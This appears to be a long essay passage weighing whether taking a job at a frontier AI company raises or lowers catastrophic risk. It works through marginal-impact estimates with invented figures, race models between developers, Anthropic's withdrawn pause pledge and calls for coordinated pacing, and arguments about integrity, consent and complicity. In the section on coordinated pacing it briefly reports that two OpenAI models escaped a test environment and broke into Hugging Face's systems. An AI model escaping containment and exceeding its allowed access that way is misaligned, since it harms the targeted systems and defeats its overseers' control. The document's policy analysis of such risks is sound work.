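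Even when a lot of safety work remains, adding people may not get it done quickly. Nate Soares gives a hypothetical example in which aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, but the other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI were 26 years away, safety work that finished all the parallel research but brought AGI forward by two years would be disastrous, because 24 years would be too short to solve those four problems.

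Soares uses this example to reject the common defence that a project is good overall because it advances safety more than capability. It shows that the defence can fail, and that researchers should compare effects on risk instead of amounts of progress. But the example assumes a long, fixed sequence of steps, which AI systems that do research might shorten. Ngo, quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?*, counts even automated safety research among current mistakes because it so closely resembles capability work.

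### Whether to join a frontier company at all

Joe Rogero, who writes about the danger of superintelligence, tells software engineers never to work at a frontier company. Rogero argues that these companies mainly speed up AI progress and that none has a workable plan for aligning a system smarter than people. Rogero also argues that commercial pressure shapes their safety research, so they favour projects that help the next product or make continued scaling look acceptable. Besides RLHF, Rogero's examples of safety work that can speed up AI are interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model and might reveal how to make it more efficient, and tests of dangerous abilities, which engineers can use as targets for improving models.

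Rogero credits the companies with some valuable safety research but doubts that one more researcher would change the outcome. New staff are unlikely to slow a company down from inside, and a junior employee may never see the information that would justify blowing the whistle. Rogero recommends policy work or independent research organisations such as METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities.

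One commenter replied that the argument fails if a frontier company has even a 20% chance of creating an aligned superintelligence, because raising that chance to 20.01% would be an extraordinary achievement for one person. A second commenter, defending Rogero, asked what harm the work might do. If nonprofit researchers would have an 80% chance of solving the problem given enough time, the commenter claimed, the person would do net harm by reducing that chance by more than 0.0025 percentage points.

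The commenter didn't show where this threshold comes from, but it is correct if one success is enough and the two chances are independent:

1. The chance that both fail is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 84%.
2. Raising the company's chance by 0.01 points helps only in the 20% of cases where the nonprofits fail. The overall gain is 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002 points.
3. Lowering the nonprofits' chance does harm only in the 80% of cases where the company fails. A reduction of 0.0025 points therefore costs 0.0025 × 0.8, or 0.002 points, which cancels the gain.

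If the nonprofits' chance of success fell by 2 percentage points for every year they lost, a speed-up of about 11 hours would reduce it by 0.0025 points. The invented figure for the thousandth engineer is far smaller, at 24 minutes, so the second commenter's own figures could favour taking the job. But raising a company's chance of success by 0.01 points, or 100 in a million, would be a remarkable achievement for one person.

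The threshold also depends heavily on the nonprofits' 80% chance of success. If that chance were only 20%, the threshold would rise to 0.01 points. An outside solution also has to reach the company that builds the system. Another reader argued that this requires safety researchers inside the company, while Rogero thought its ordinary engineers could apply a good enough manual. Rogero's advice is strongest for someone who thinks outside research is likely to succeed with more time and company research is almost certain to fail. People who don't share both beliefs have less reason to rule out every job.

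80,000 Hours distinguishes between roles. It favours technical safety research, some governance work, designing rules for safe releases, and information security, such as preventing model theft. It thinks securing powerful systems is probably beneficial even at an irresponsible company. It recommends avoiding most jobs in capability research, sales, marketing, fundraising and operations unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leadership. It also guesses that much alignment research reduces risk overall even when it speeds up AI, but acknowledges that people disagree strongly about which research does so.

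This is more useful than judging a company as a whole, but a job title doesn't settle what someone will end up doing. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* warns that managers can move safety staff to product work and dismiss those who refuse. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to apply for other jobs. It advises people to notice if their role changes, and to keep enough savings and friends outside the company to be able to leave.

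Critics also object to how 80,000 Hours applies its distinction. According to the same critique, its job board has listed commercial and engineering roles at these companies, and many readers may apply without seeing the warnings in its guide. 80,000 Hours replied that even some non-safety roles could be the best next step for some people. A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* thinks the organization's approval drew ethically motivated people away from universities, which weakened academics as independent critics and government advisers. That loss belongs in the comparison between a job at one of these companies and a person's best alternative.

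### The completed calculation

To include the benefits of safety work in the earlier example, suppose that 1,000 safety researchers together reduce the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points over three years. All the numbers are again invented.

1. The average researcher reduces the risk by 0.02 / 1,000, or 20 in a million.
2. Because the best projects already have people working on them, one more researcher is half as effective as the average. The benefit is 10 in a million.
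3. Adding a capability researcher to the field for three years speeds AI up by 1.3 hours. The safety researcher's side effect is a fifth of that, or about 16 minutes, which is 0.00003 years.
4. If a year's delay would cut the risk by 2 points, the side effect adds 0.00003 × 0.02, or 0.6 in a million.

The net benefit is a 9.4-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, or about 75,000 expected lives saved if a catastrophe would kill everyone. This assumes that nobody else would have done the person's work. If someone else would have done 70% of it, the benefit and the harm both shrink to 30% of their size, and the net benefit falls to about 2.8 in a million. Reducing both by the same factor can't turn a net benefit into a net harm.

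Changing the other assumptions can.

| Risk cut by all 1,000 researchers | Risk cut by a year's delay | Benefit per million | Cost per million | Net per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 points | 10 | 0.6 | +9.4 |
| 2 points | 10 points | 10 | 3 | +7 |
| 0.2 points | 2 points | 1 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| 0.2 points | 10 points | 1 | 3 | −2 |

With these inputs, the job reduces risk if the work of all 1,000 researchers over three years would reduce risk more than a 22-day delay would. Someone optimistic about safety research will think they can easily do this, while someone who shares Rogero's view of the companies' research may think they can't.

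The 16 minutes is an average, and a few projects may have much larger side effects. If one safety researcher in a hundred produced something that brought AI forward by three days, this would add 43 minutes to the average and raise the cost in the first row from 0.6 to about 2.2 in a million. The job's benefit would still exceed its cost there, but not in the third row, where the benefit is only 1 in a million. A researcher who can tell in advance that a project will make models much easier to sell should use an estimate for that project instead of the average.

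Working outside the company could still be better. In the first row, an outside job with no side effect would be better if it kept more than 94% of the benefit. That is possible for research that doesn't need the newest models but unlikely for research that does. In the last row, the researcher would do less harm by leaving AI altogether.

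## The argument that a careful company should be in the race

A safety researcher at a frontier company helps the company as well as the research, so part of the sum is whether the world is better off with that company in it. Anthropic has argued at length that it is. The argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not a careful company takes part.
2. A careful company with some of the most capable models can reduce the danger in ways that outsiders and careless companies can't.
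3. Its presence doesn't speed up or intensify the race enough to cancel that benefit.
4. It will stay careful when care becomes expensive.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. A company could do excellent safety research and still cause net harm by spurring its rivals on, and one that gave up its caution under pressure would just be another competitor.

### Anthropic's version

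Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave research as a major reason for the company to exist. Anthropic argued that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It added that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will need such models to prove it. The company admitted that this research might hasten dangerous technology, and said that it generally didn't publish its capability research. It had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and released it only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

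Anthropic's next steps would depend on how hard safety turned out to be. If the problem was hard but solvable, the company would find safe training methods and spread them. If it couldn't be solved, the company's job would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. Anthropic said it should act as though this worst case might be true until it had enough evidence that it wasn't.

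Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how Anthropic hopes to improve its rivals too, which he calls a "Race to the Top". The company publishes safety methods that others can copy, and its responsible practices attract good staff. When a candidate accepts a job because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

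In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 statement, Matuschak finds the statement unpersuasive because it never discusses incentives. Founders, funders and employees would all gain from going faster, and he asks why they would resist. He also asks why other companies would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work. Amodei's recruiting story is a partial answer to the second question but not to the first.

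### Would someone else build it anyway?

If Anthropic closed in 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would go on training larger models, and would probably hire many of its staff. But without Anthropic competing against them, they might take longer to reach powerful AI, and the extra time could be valuable.

The argument also holds only for each company separately. If all of them stopped, nobody would build the technology, at least for a while. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved to Anthropic in late 2025 to help design Claude's character, thinks the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the risk of developing it. In his view, the only good reason to try is that someone else might build it instead, and the proper solution is an enforced agreement that nobody builds it until people understand how to do so safely. But Amodei considers a general pause infeasible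 and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and people would lose the benefits.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show how competition can make teams less careful than any of them would like. Their model works like this:

1. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and *μ* (mu). A larger *μ* means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.
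2. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest *c − s* builds AI first, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Here *e* measures the hostility between teams. If it is 0, they don't mind who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

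Suppose two teams have *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, and neither knows how capable anyone is. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning and there is no disaster. But a team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth 0.01. It also adds a one-point chance of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The team therefore gains by lowering its safety, and the other team has the same incentive.

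Both teams keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50% and winning is worth only half as much, so a further cut would lose a team as much as it gained. Each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, so the race leaves both worse off by their own standards.

For *n* teams, the general result is:

*Chance of disaster = 1 − μ / (e × n)*

If the formula gives a negative number, the chance is zero. Adding a third team to the example raises the risk from 50% to 67%, because each team is less likely to win and so loses less by being reckless. Halving the hostility between two teams removes the risk. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend that teams build trust, share discoveries or merge.

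In this example, more information increases the risk, which rises to 67% if the two teams learn their own capabilities or everyone's. Extra teams don't always increase the danger, though. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

Armstrong and colleagues' equations can be extended to a case they don't consider, in which one team insists on complete safety whatever its rivals do. An ordinary team that chooses safety level *s* against that team wins with probability 1 − *s*²/2. Its expected payoff, *s* × (1 − *s*²/2), is highest when *s* is about 0.82. At that level, it wins two-thirds of the time and causes a disaster in 18% of its wins, so the overall risk of disaster is 12%. The table gives results for this and other races, using the same invented inputs.

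| Teams in the race | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary teams | 50% |
| Three ordinary teams | 67% |
| One ordinary team and one fully careful team | 12% |
| Two ordinary teams and one fully careful team | 50% |

A careful company helps a great deal if it replaces an ordinary one. If it instead joins two companies that are already racing, it makes almost no difference, because it wins less than 4% of the time and the other two still compete with each other. If it joins them and later starts to behave as they do, it raises the risk from 50% to 67%.

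Each company's belief that it is especially careful creates a danger. Suppose the founders of three companies all think that they are the most careful. At most one can be right, but all three have a reason to enter, and each new entrant gives the others more evidence that somebody will build AI anyway. This can happen even if everyone is sincere, which fits what Coxon said about the beliefs of Anthropic's staff.

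The model leaves out two things that matter for Anthropic. It doesn't include how soon AI arrives, so it can't measure the harm of speeding up AI development. It also doesn't include any way for one team to make another safer, so it can't show the benefit of a race to the top.

### The world with and without Anthropic

Carlsmith feels worse about an imagined AI industry without Anthropic than about today's. He thinks a company at the frontier can set good norms, study the newest models and share its findings, give the public credible evidence of danger, and support the right regulations and pauses. He judges that, in expectation, these benefits outweigh the harm Anthropic does by speeding up AI and intensifying the race. But he is less sure of this than he would like to be, and he is wary of any benefit that depends on the company making a crippling commercial sacrifice.

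Carlsmith also points out that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might be making OpenAI more careful, others might be speeding it up, and others might be in government or universities. He considers the concentration of safety researchers at one company a real drawback, and one argument that Anthropic could be doing net harm.

There is decent evidence that Anthropic's scaling policy has influenced governments and rival companies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that frameworks like it became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. It's harder to know whether a respected university or a company slightly behind the frontier could have had the same influence.

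Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic can do more to improve other companies' practices when it leads, but that leading also accelerates the field. He adds that this race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argues from this admission that a company has less reason to be first if it can improve its rivals' behaviour from second place. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better practices, and that even its best practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require.

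Anthropic seems to have become less cautious about leading the field. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical essay on an effective altruism forum, its leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later described Claude 3 Opus and its successors as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. By September 2026, Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* was describing the frontier as dominated by Anthropic and OpenAI. A company in that position can't plausibly say that it only follows its competitors. Because it probably has a large effect on the pace of AI, its defenders have to show that it also has a large influence on safety.

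None of this settles whether a particular person should work there. Carlsmith thinks someone can do good inside an organisation that does net harm, if their own work pushes it in a better direction. But he expects most staff at such an organisation to strengthen whatever it already does, so a person who relies on being an exception needs a specific reason to think they are one.

### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

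The best test of whether Anthropic will stay careful under pressure is what happened to its promise to pause training. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic said it planned to make commitments that outsiders could check, and that September it published its responsible scaling policy. In the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic accepted that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its ability to follow its safety procedures. This promise didn't depend on what competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards to keep the risk acceptable.

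Anthropic removed it in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, the company separates its own plans from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Instead it makes three promises that depend on its competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or have dramatically accelerated AI progress.

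| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
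| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table doesn't cover a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation that worries people most. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases outside the table.

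Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this situation hadn't yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the new approach was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

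But a promise to stop matters only when a company is strongly tempted to continue, and Anthropic withdrew this one before having to act on it. It had also anticipated the competition, warning in 2023, months before making the promise, that rapid progress might trigger competitive races. Critics conclude that commercial pressure can reshape even the company's central commitment. Other companies may also find it easier to weaken their own promises now that the company best known for caution has done so.

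Anthropic (2026) said the new version would make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable, and in some ways it does. Anthropic now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to admit when a model poses a significant risk even if its rivals' models are as bad. If the company goes ahead largely because others pose the same danger, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to take a large risk quietly, but they don't require anyone to refuse it.

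In the race model, a team that insists on complete safety achieves almost nothing against two ordinary rivals, which supports Anthropic's reasoning. The model undermines that reasoning when there is only one rival, which raises its own safety level from 0.5 to 0.82 because it no longer has to cut so many corners to win. An unconditional promise can therefore make a race safer, provided the rival believes it. If Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead of everyone else, the promise may have been worth more than Anthropic now assumes, though a third company close behind would remove most of this effect.

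Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's record is mixed. The pressure on the company has also grown. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic called for a slower pace in September 2026 while preparing to sell shares to the public. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may at some point be obliged to drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

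People can reasonably expect Anthropic to be somewhat more careful than its main rivals. After February 2026, it is much less reasonable to expect the company to be as careful as the danger requires, regardless of what it must give up. An employee who can justify their job only by assuming that level of care should probably look for a different job.

### Does the prisoner's dilemma oblige a company to stop?

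In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives payoffs for a race between two developers who are either always safe or always unsafe. If unsafe development has a 30% chance of disaster (a figure chosen for illustration), each developer can expect these payoffs:

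| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You are safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| You are unsafe | 85 | 48 |

Each developer does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does, so both are unsafe and each gets 48, when each could have had 59 if both had been safe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same problem between countries. A country that pauses alone loses ground to its opponent immediately, whereas the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future.

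Some philosophers think a person in this situation should follow the policy they would want everyone in the same position to follow. On that view, Anthropic ought to stop, because it would want all the companies to stop. Carlsmith replies that this reasoning applies only to rivals whose decisions resemble one's own. Some companies' stated beliefs and intentions suggest that they would race even if everyone else agreed not to. Anthropic's choice isn't linked to theirs, so it would give up its influence by stopping without making them stop.

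The argument that a careful company should be in the race is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic has to shut down alone. But Anthropic could accept the argument and still offer to stop if the others do. The argument also depends on judging rivals correctly, and every company can describe the others as determined to race and point to their behaviour as proof.

The dilemma also changes as the danger grows. In the same experiment, once unsafe development has more than about a 52% chance of disaster, a developer does better by being safe if its rival is safe. Up to about 92%, it still does better by being unsafe if its rival is unsafe. Between those levels, the problem is whether each developer can trust the other to be safe.

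### Stopping if others stop

Conditional restraint is a promise to slow down or stop if rivals verifiably do the same. A company gives up much less by making this promise than by stopping alone, and the promise tests whether the company is racing only because others are.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would keep such a bargain. Each can change its speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than AI can at full speed, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading company gets ahead of it. A disaster ends both companies' profits for good. If both start level with safety knowledge, they earn more by keeping pace with it than by racing when:

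*h > (1 − g) × (α − β)*

Here *h* is the constant yearly rate of disaster that would be as bad for the companies as the changing risk from racing, and *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the maximum speed of AI progress. A company's profits grow at rate *α* when its own AI improves at full speed, and shrink at rate *β* when its rival's AI does. If *α* is 30% a year, *β* is 20% and *g* is a half (again invented figures), restraint is better for the companies when *h* is above 5% a year.

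Even then, the bargain may fail. A company that speeds up alone gains the full 30% and leaves its rival to bear the 20% loss. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low, and that their strategy of mutual restraint prevails when the danger is high. At intermediate levels of danger, both are stable, so each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Companies that also cared about the deaths a disaster would cause would find restraint easier to sustain.

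Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when companies can hide new models for a time, because a company that cheats can gain a longer lead before its rival responds. In the older race model, knowing about rivals makes the danger worse. The results differ because teams in the older model choose only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to a broken promise by racing again. Openness about capabilities may therefore help only if companies have a bargain to enforce.

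*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, asks for the means to make such a bargain. It says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that the world lacks the technical and political tools to slow everyone together. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories asked governments to prepare those tools, not to slow AI immediately. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment on the statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that survival requires coordination.

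The signatories didn't all want the same thing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

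Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cites the Hugging Face attack and the growing ability of AI to build its own successors as reasons to slow down. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
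2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Amodei says that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of checking that everyone complies.

The order makes sense, because companies can't rely on each other's promises to slow down if nobody can see what the others are doing internally. In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and wider powers to control the pace of frontier AI development. Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

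His rivals' replies were encouraging but vague. Sam Altman agreed that pacing was needed and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, expressed support, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". But Musk then said that research itself was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Keeping abilities from the public wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model in an internal test.

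Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition.

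Sacks has some reason to be suspicious. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing their commercial advantage, which is convenient for a company in the lead. But a rule can protect the leading companies and still reduce the danger. A better test is whether the rule would restrain Anthropic's own strongest models, and a waiting period before those models help build their successors would restrain them.

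These replies weaken the claim that rivals would race regardless, at least among the American companies. A company also has less excuse for not making a specific offer, such as to accept a stated speed limit as soon as two named competitors do. For now, governments are the larger obstacle.

Amodei's case for pacing also raises the standard Anthropic has to meet. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the real dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If so, the time lost to Anthropic's competition with OpenAI was valuable too. Suppose, with invented figures, that two more years would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, or 5 percentage points a year. If Anthropic's presence has brought powerful AI forward by three months, it has added about 1.25 points to the risk, and its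 research and influence have to remove more than that to make the world safer overall.

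## Whether taking part can be wrong even when the sum is positive

Taking a job at a frontier company could be wrong even if it would lower the chance of catastrophe. Most people think it is wrong to do certain things to others, or to help do them, even when the overall result would be better. Philosophers have debated this for decades using the example of a chemist offered a job in weapons research.

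### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams introduced the example of George in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George is a chemist without a job, and his children are suffering as a result. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the laboratory's work will continue whatever George does. If he refuses, the post will go to a chemist with no such scruples, who would probably pursue the research more zealously.

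If only results count, George should take the job, because his family gains and the weapons advance more slowly. Williams doesn't dispute that the results would be better, but he objects to the underlying assumption that George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent another chemist from doing as for what he does himself. Williams calls this idea negative responsibility.

Williams uses "integrity" to mean the connection between a person's actions and their deepest commitments. If George has to abandon his opposition to these weapons whenever someone else's ambitions change which choice has the better consequences, his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Adding his distress to the calculation doesn't solve the problem, because it would usually count for little, and only as an unpleasant experience, while George sees it as a sign that the work is wrong.

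The case alone doesn't show that George should refuse. Williams writes that such considerations "do not in themselves give solutions", although he adds that, seen this way, taking the job would be wrong. In another of his cases, a captain in South America is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers to free nineteen if Jim, a traveller, kills one himself. Here Williams thinks Jim should probably do it. A commitment can therefore give way when enough lives depend on it. If George's rival would certainly cause thousands of deaths, George's position would look much more like Jim's. A safety researcher is somewhere between the two, with far more lives at stake than Jim but no certainty of saving any of them.

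MacAskill adds that integrity depends on what a person is really committed to. A climate campaigner may hate the thought of working for an oil company, but the hatred is a mistake if their deeper commitment is to limiting climate change and the salary would fund efforts to do that. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to support Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing the job would have.

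This answers the objection for many safety researchers, whose daily work is meant to reduce the danger they fear. It works less well for a pretraining engineer, who helps build the systems they fear. Engels's case was different because his firm gave him money for his cause without making the thing he most wanted to prevent.

### Putting other people at risk

Other objections are based on the right to life of the people the work may kill, rather than on the integrity of the person who takes the job. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, treats that right as the starting point for thinking about extinction from AI, because people need to be alive to enjoy any other right.

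But a right against every risk would forbid almost everything. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that even crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe. There must be a limit below which a risk is acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson put his limit for extinction from AI at 2%, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't name a figure, but thinks the present risk is far above any limit he would accept. He also warns against applying a limit to each new model separately. If every release had a 2% chance of ending humanity, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases.

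A single employee is much further below any such limit than the industry is. In the invented example of the thousandth engineer, a speed-up of 24 minutes causes 7,200 expected deaths but raises each person's chance of dying by only 0.9 in a million, which is about the average person's risk of dying in an ordinary hour. If rights protect people only from serious risks to themselves, the engineer may violate nobody's rights when acting alone. A large investor could more easily violate them, because bringing AI forward by a month would, on the same assumptions, add about one chance in 600 to everyone's risk of death. A safety researcher whose work lowers the total risk does not violate anyone's rights in this way.

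Consent matters too, because people can agree to take risks that it would be wrong to force on them. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, but the driver at least asked them, whereas AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

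The first nuclear test, in July 1945, is a precedent for this. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and thought ignition very unlikely, but their report recommended more work. The test went ahead without the agreement of anyone outside the project.

Häggström acknowledges that requiring everybody's individual consent would give each person a veto over any large project. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In August 2025, he saw no sign of either condition being met.

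Without that consent, a pretraining engineer helps create a risk that the public hasn't accepted, and an investor helps fund it. Safety researchers have a better defense, since people don't normally need permission to reduce a danger someone else created. An engineer can repair a leaking dam without first asking everyone in the valley below. But if the repair lets the owner store more water, the people below have a new reason to object. Safety work that makes a model easier to sell is open to the same objection.

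### Harm as a means and as a side effect

In many moral theories, using harm as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. A surgeon who kills one patient for organs that will save five others needs that patient to die. A pilot who bombs a weapons factory to end a war may know that civilians nearby will die, but the plan would work just as well if they all survived. MacAskill thinks the bombing can be justified if the good clearly exceeds the harm, but he doubts that anyone should cause 100 civilian deaths to prevent 101.

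Nobody at a frontier company needs a catastrophe for their plans to succeed. The pretraining engineer intends to make a model more capable, the investor intends to make money, and the safety researcher intends to make the model safer. For all three, extinction would be a side effect. The engineer is in a slightly worse position morally than the safety researcher, because the engineer deliberately produces the capability that creates the danger, while the researcher may produce it only by accident. An exception would be someone who speeds AI up in the hope that a small disaster will frighten governments into acting, because that person would be using the victims as a means to an end.

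### Complicity in what the company does

A person can also be responsible for helping others do wrong, which is called complicity. An engineer whose individual effect is negligible could then share responsibility for the much larger risk that the company creates. But complicity requires that the company is acting wrongly, so someone who thinks Anthropic's work is justified overall has no reason to think its staff are complicit.

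In *Complicitous Accountability* (Kutz, 2010), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that each of the airmen who firebombed Dresden in the Second World War is accountable for the raid because each intentionally took part. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains that people usually assume they are responsible for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could have controlled it. But when a large group does something terrible, each member may be able to say truthfully that they made no difference and had no control.

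Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), quotes his general principle, which makes people accountable for what they do together "independently of the actual difference I make". It also describes two cases that resemble jobs in AI:

- An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that they go into land mines as well as consumer goods. Kutz thinks the engineer is complicit, despite having doubts about the company's aims.
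- Miriam, who has pacifist leanings, works in a university laboratory on technology that the US Defense Department pays for and will probably use in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

On this account, a pretraining engineer takes part in whatever wrong the company does, even if they are easy to replace. So does someone who buys shares to finance training, though probably not someone whose pension fund holds a few without their knowledge. A safety researcher who claims to have nothing to do with the company's models sounds a lot like Miriam.

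Pauer-Studer finds Kutz's argument too dependent on psychology, because some people are very good at deceiving themselves about their work, and would instead ask whether a person's description of their job is coherent given the institution's rules and aims. This test is useful for safety staff. A researcher who claims to prevent dangerous releases describes the job accurately only if the company sometimes delays or changes a release because of what the safety team finds.

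Kutz's principle shows who is involved, but it is less helpful for comparing degrees of blame. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, distinguish people who commit a wrong together from people who are complicit in it, meaning that they make a secondary contribution to somebody else's wrong. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, gives this formula for how much blame a complicit person deserves:

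*Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)*

Responsibility depends on whether the person acts freely, knows that they are contributing and knows that the act is wrong. Badness is how bad the main wrong is. Contribution depends on how central the person's part is, how close it comes to the harm, whether anyone can reverse it and how much the person helps to plan the wrong. Shared purpose is how far the person wants what the wrongdoers want. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but has a responsibility of zero and deserves no blame.

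The table applies the formula to AI, assuming that a frontier company does wrong by exposing people to an unacceptable risk. All the scores are invented and run from 0 to 1, with badness set at 0.8 throughout.

| Person | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining engineer who thinks AI is safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Pretraining engineer who fears AI | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.36 |
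| Investor who fears AI | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Safety researcher who fears AI | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |

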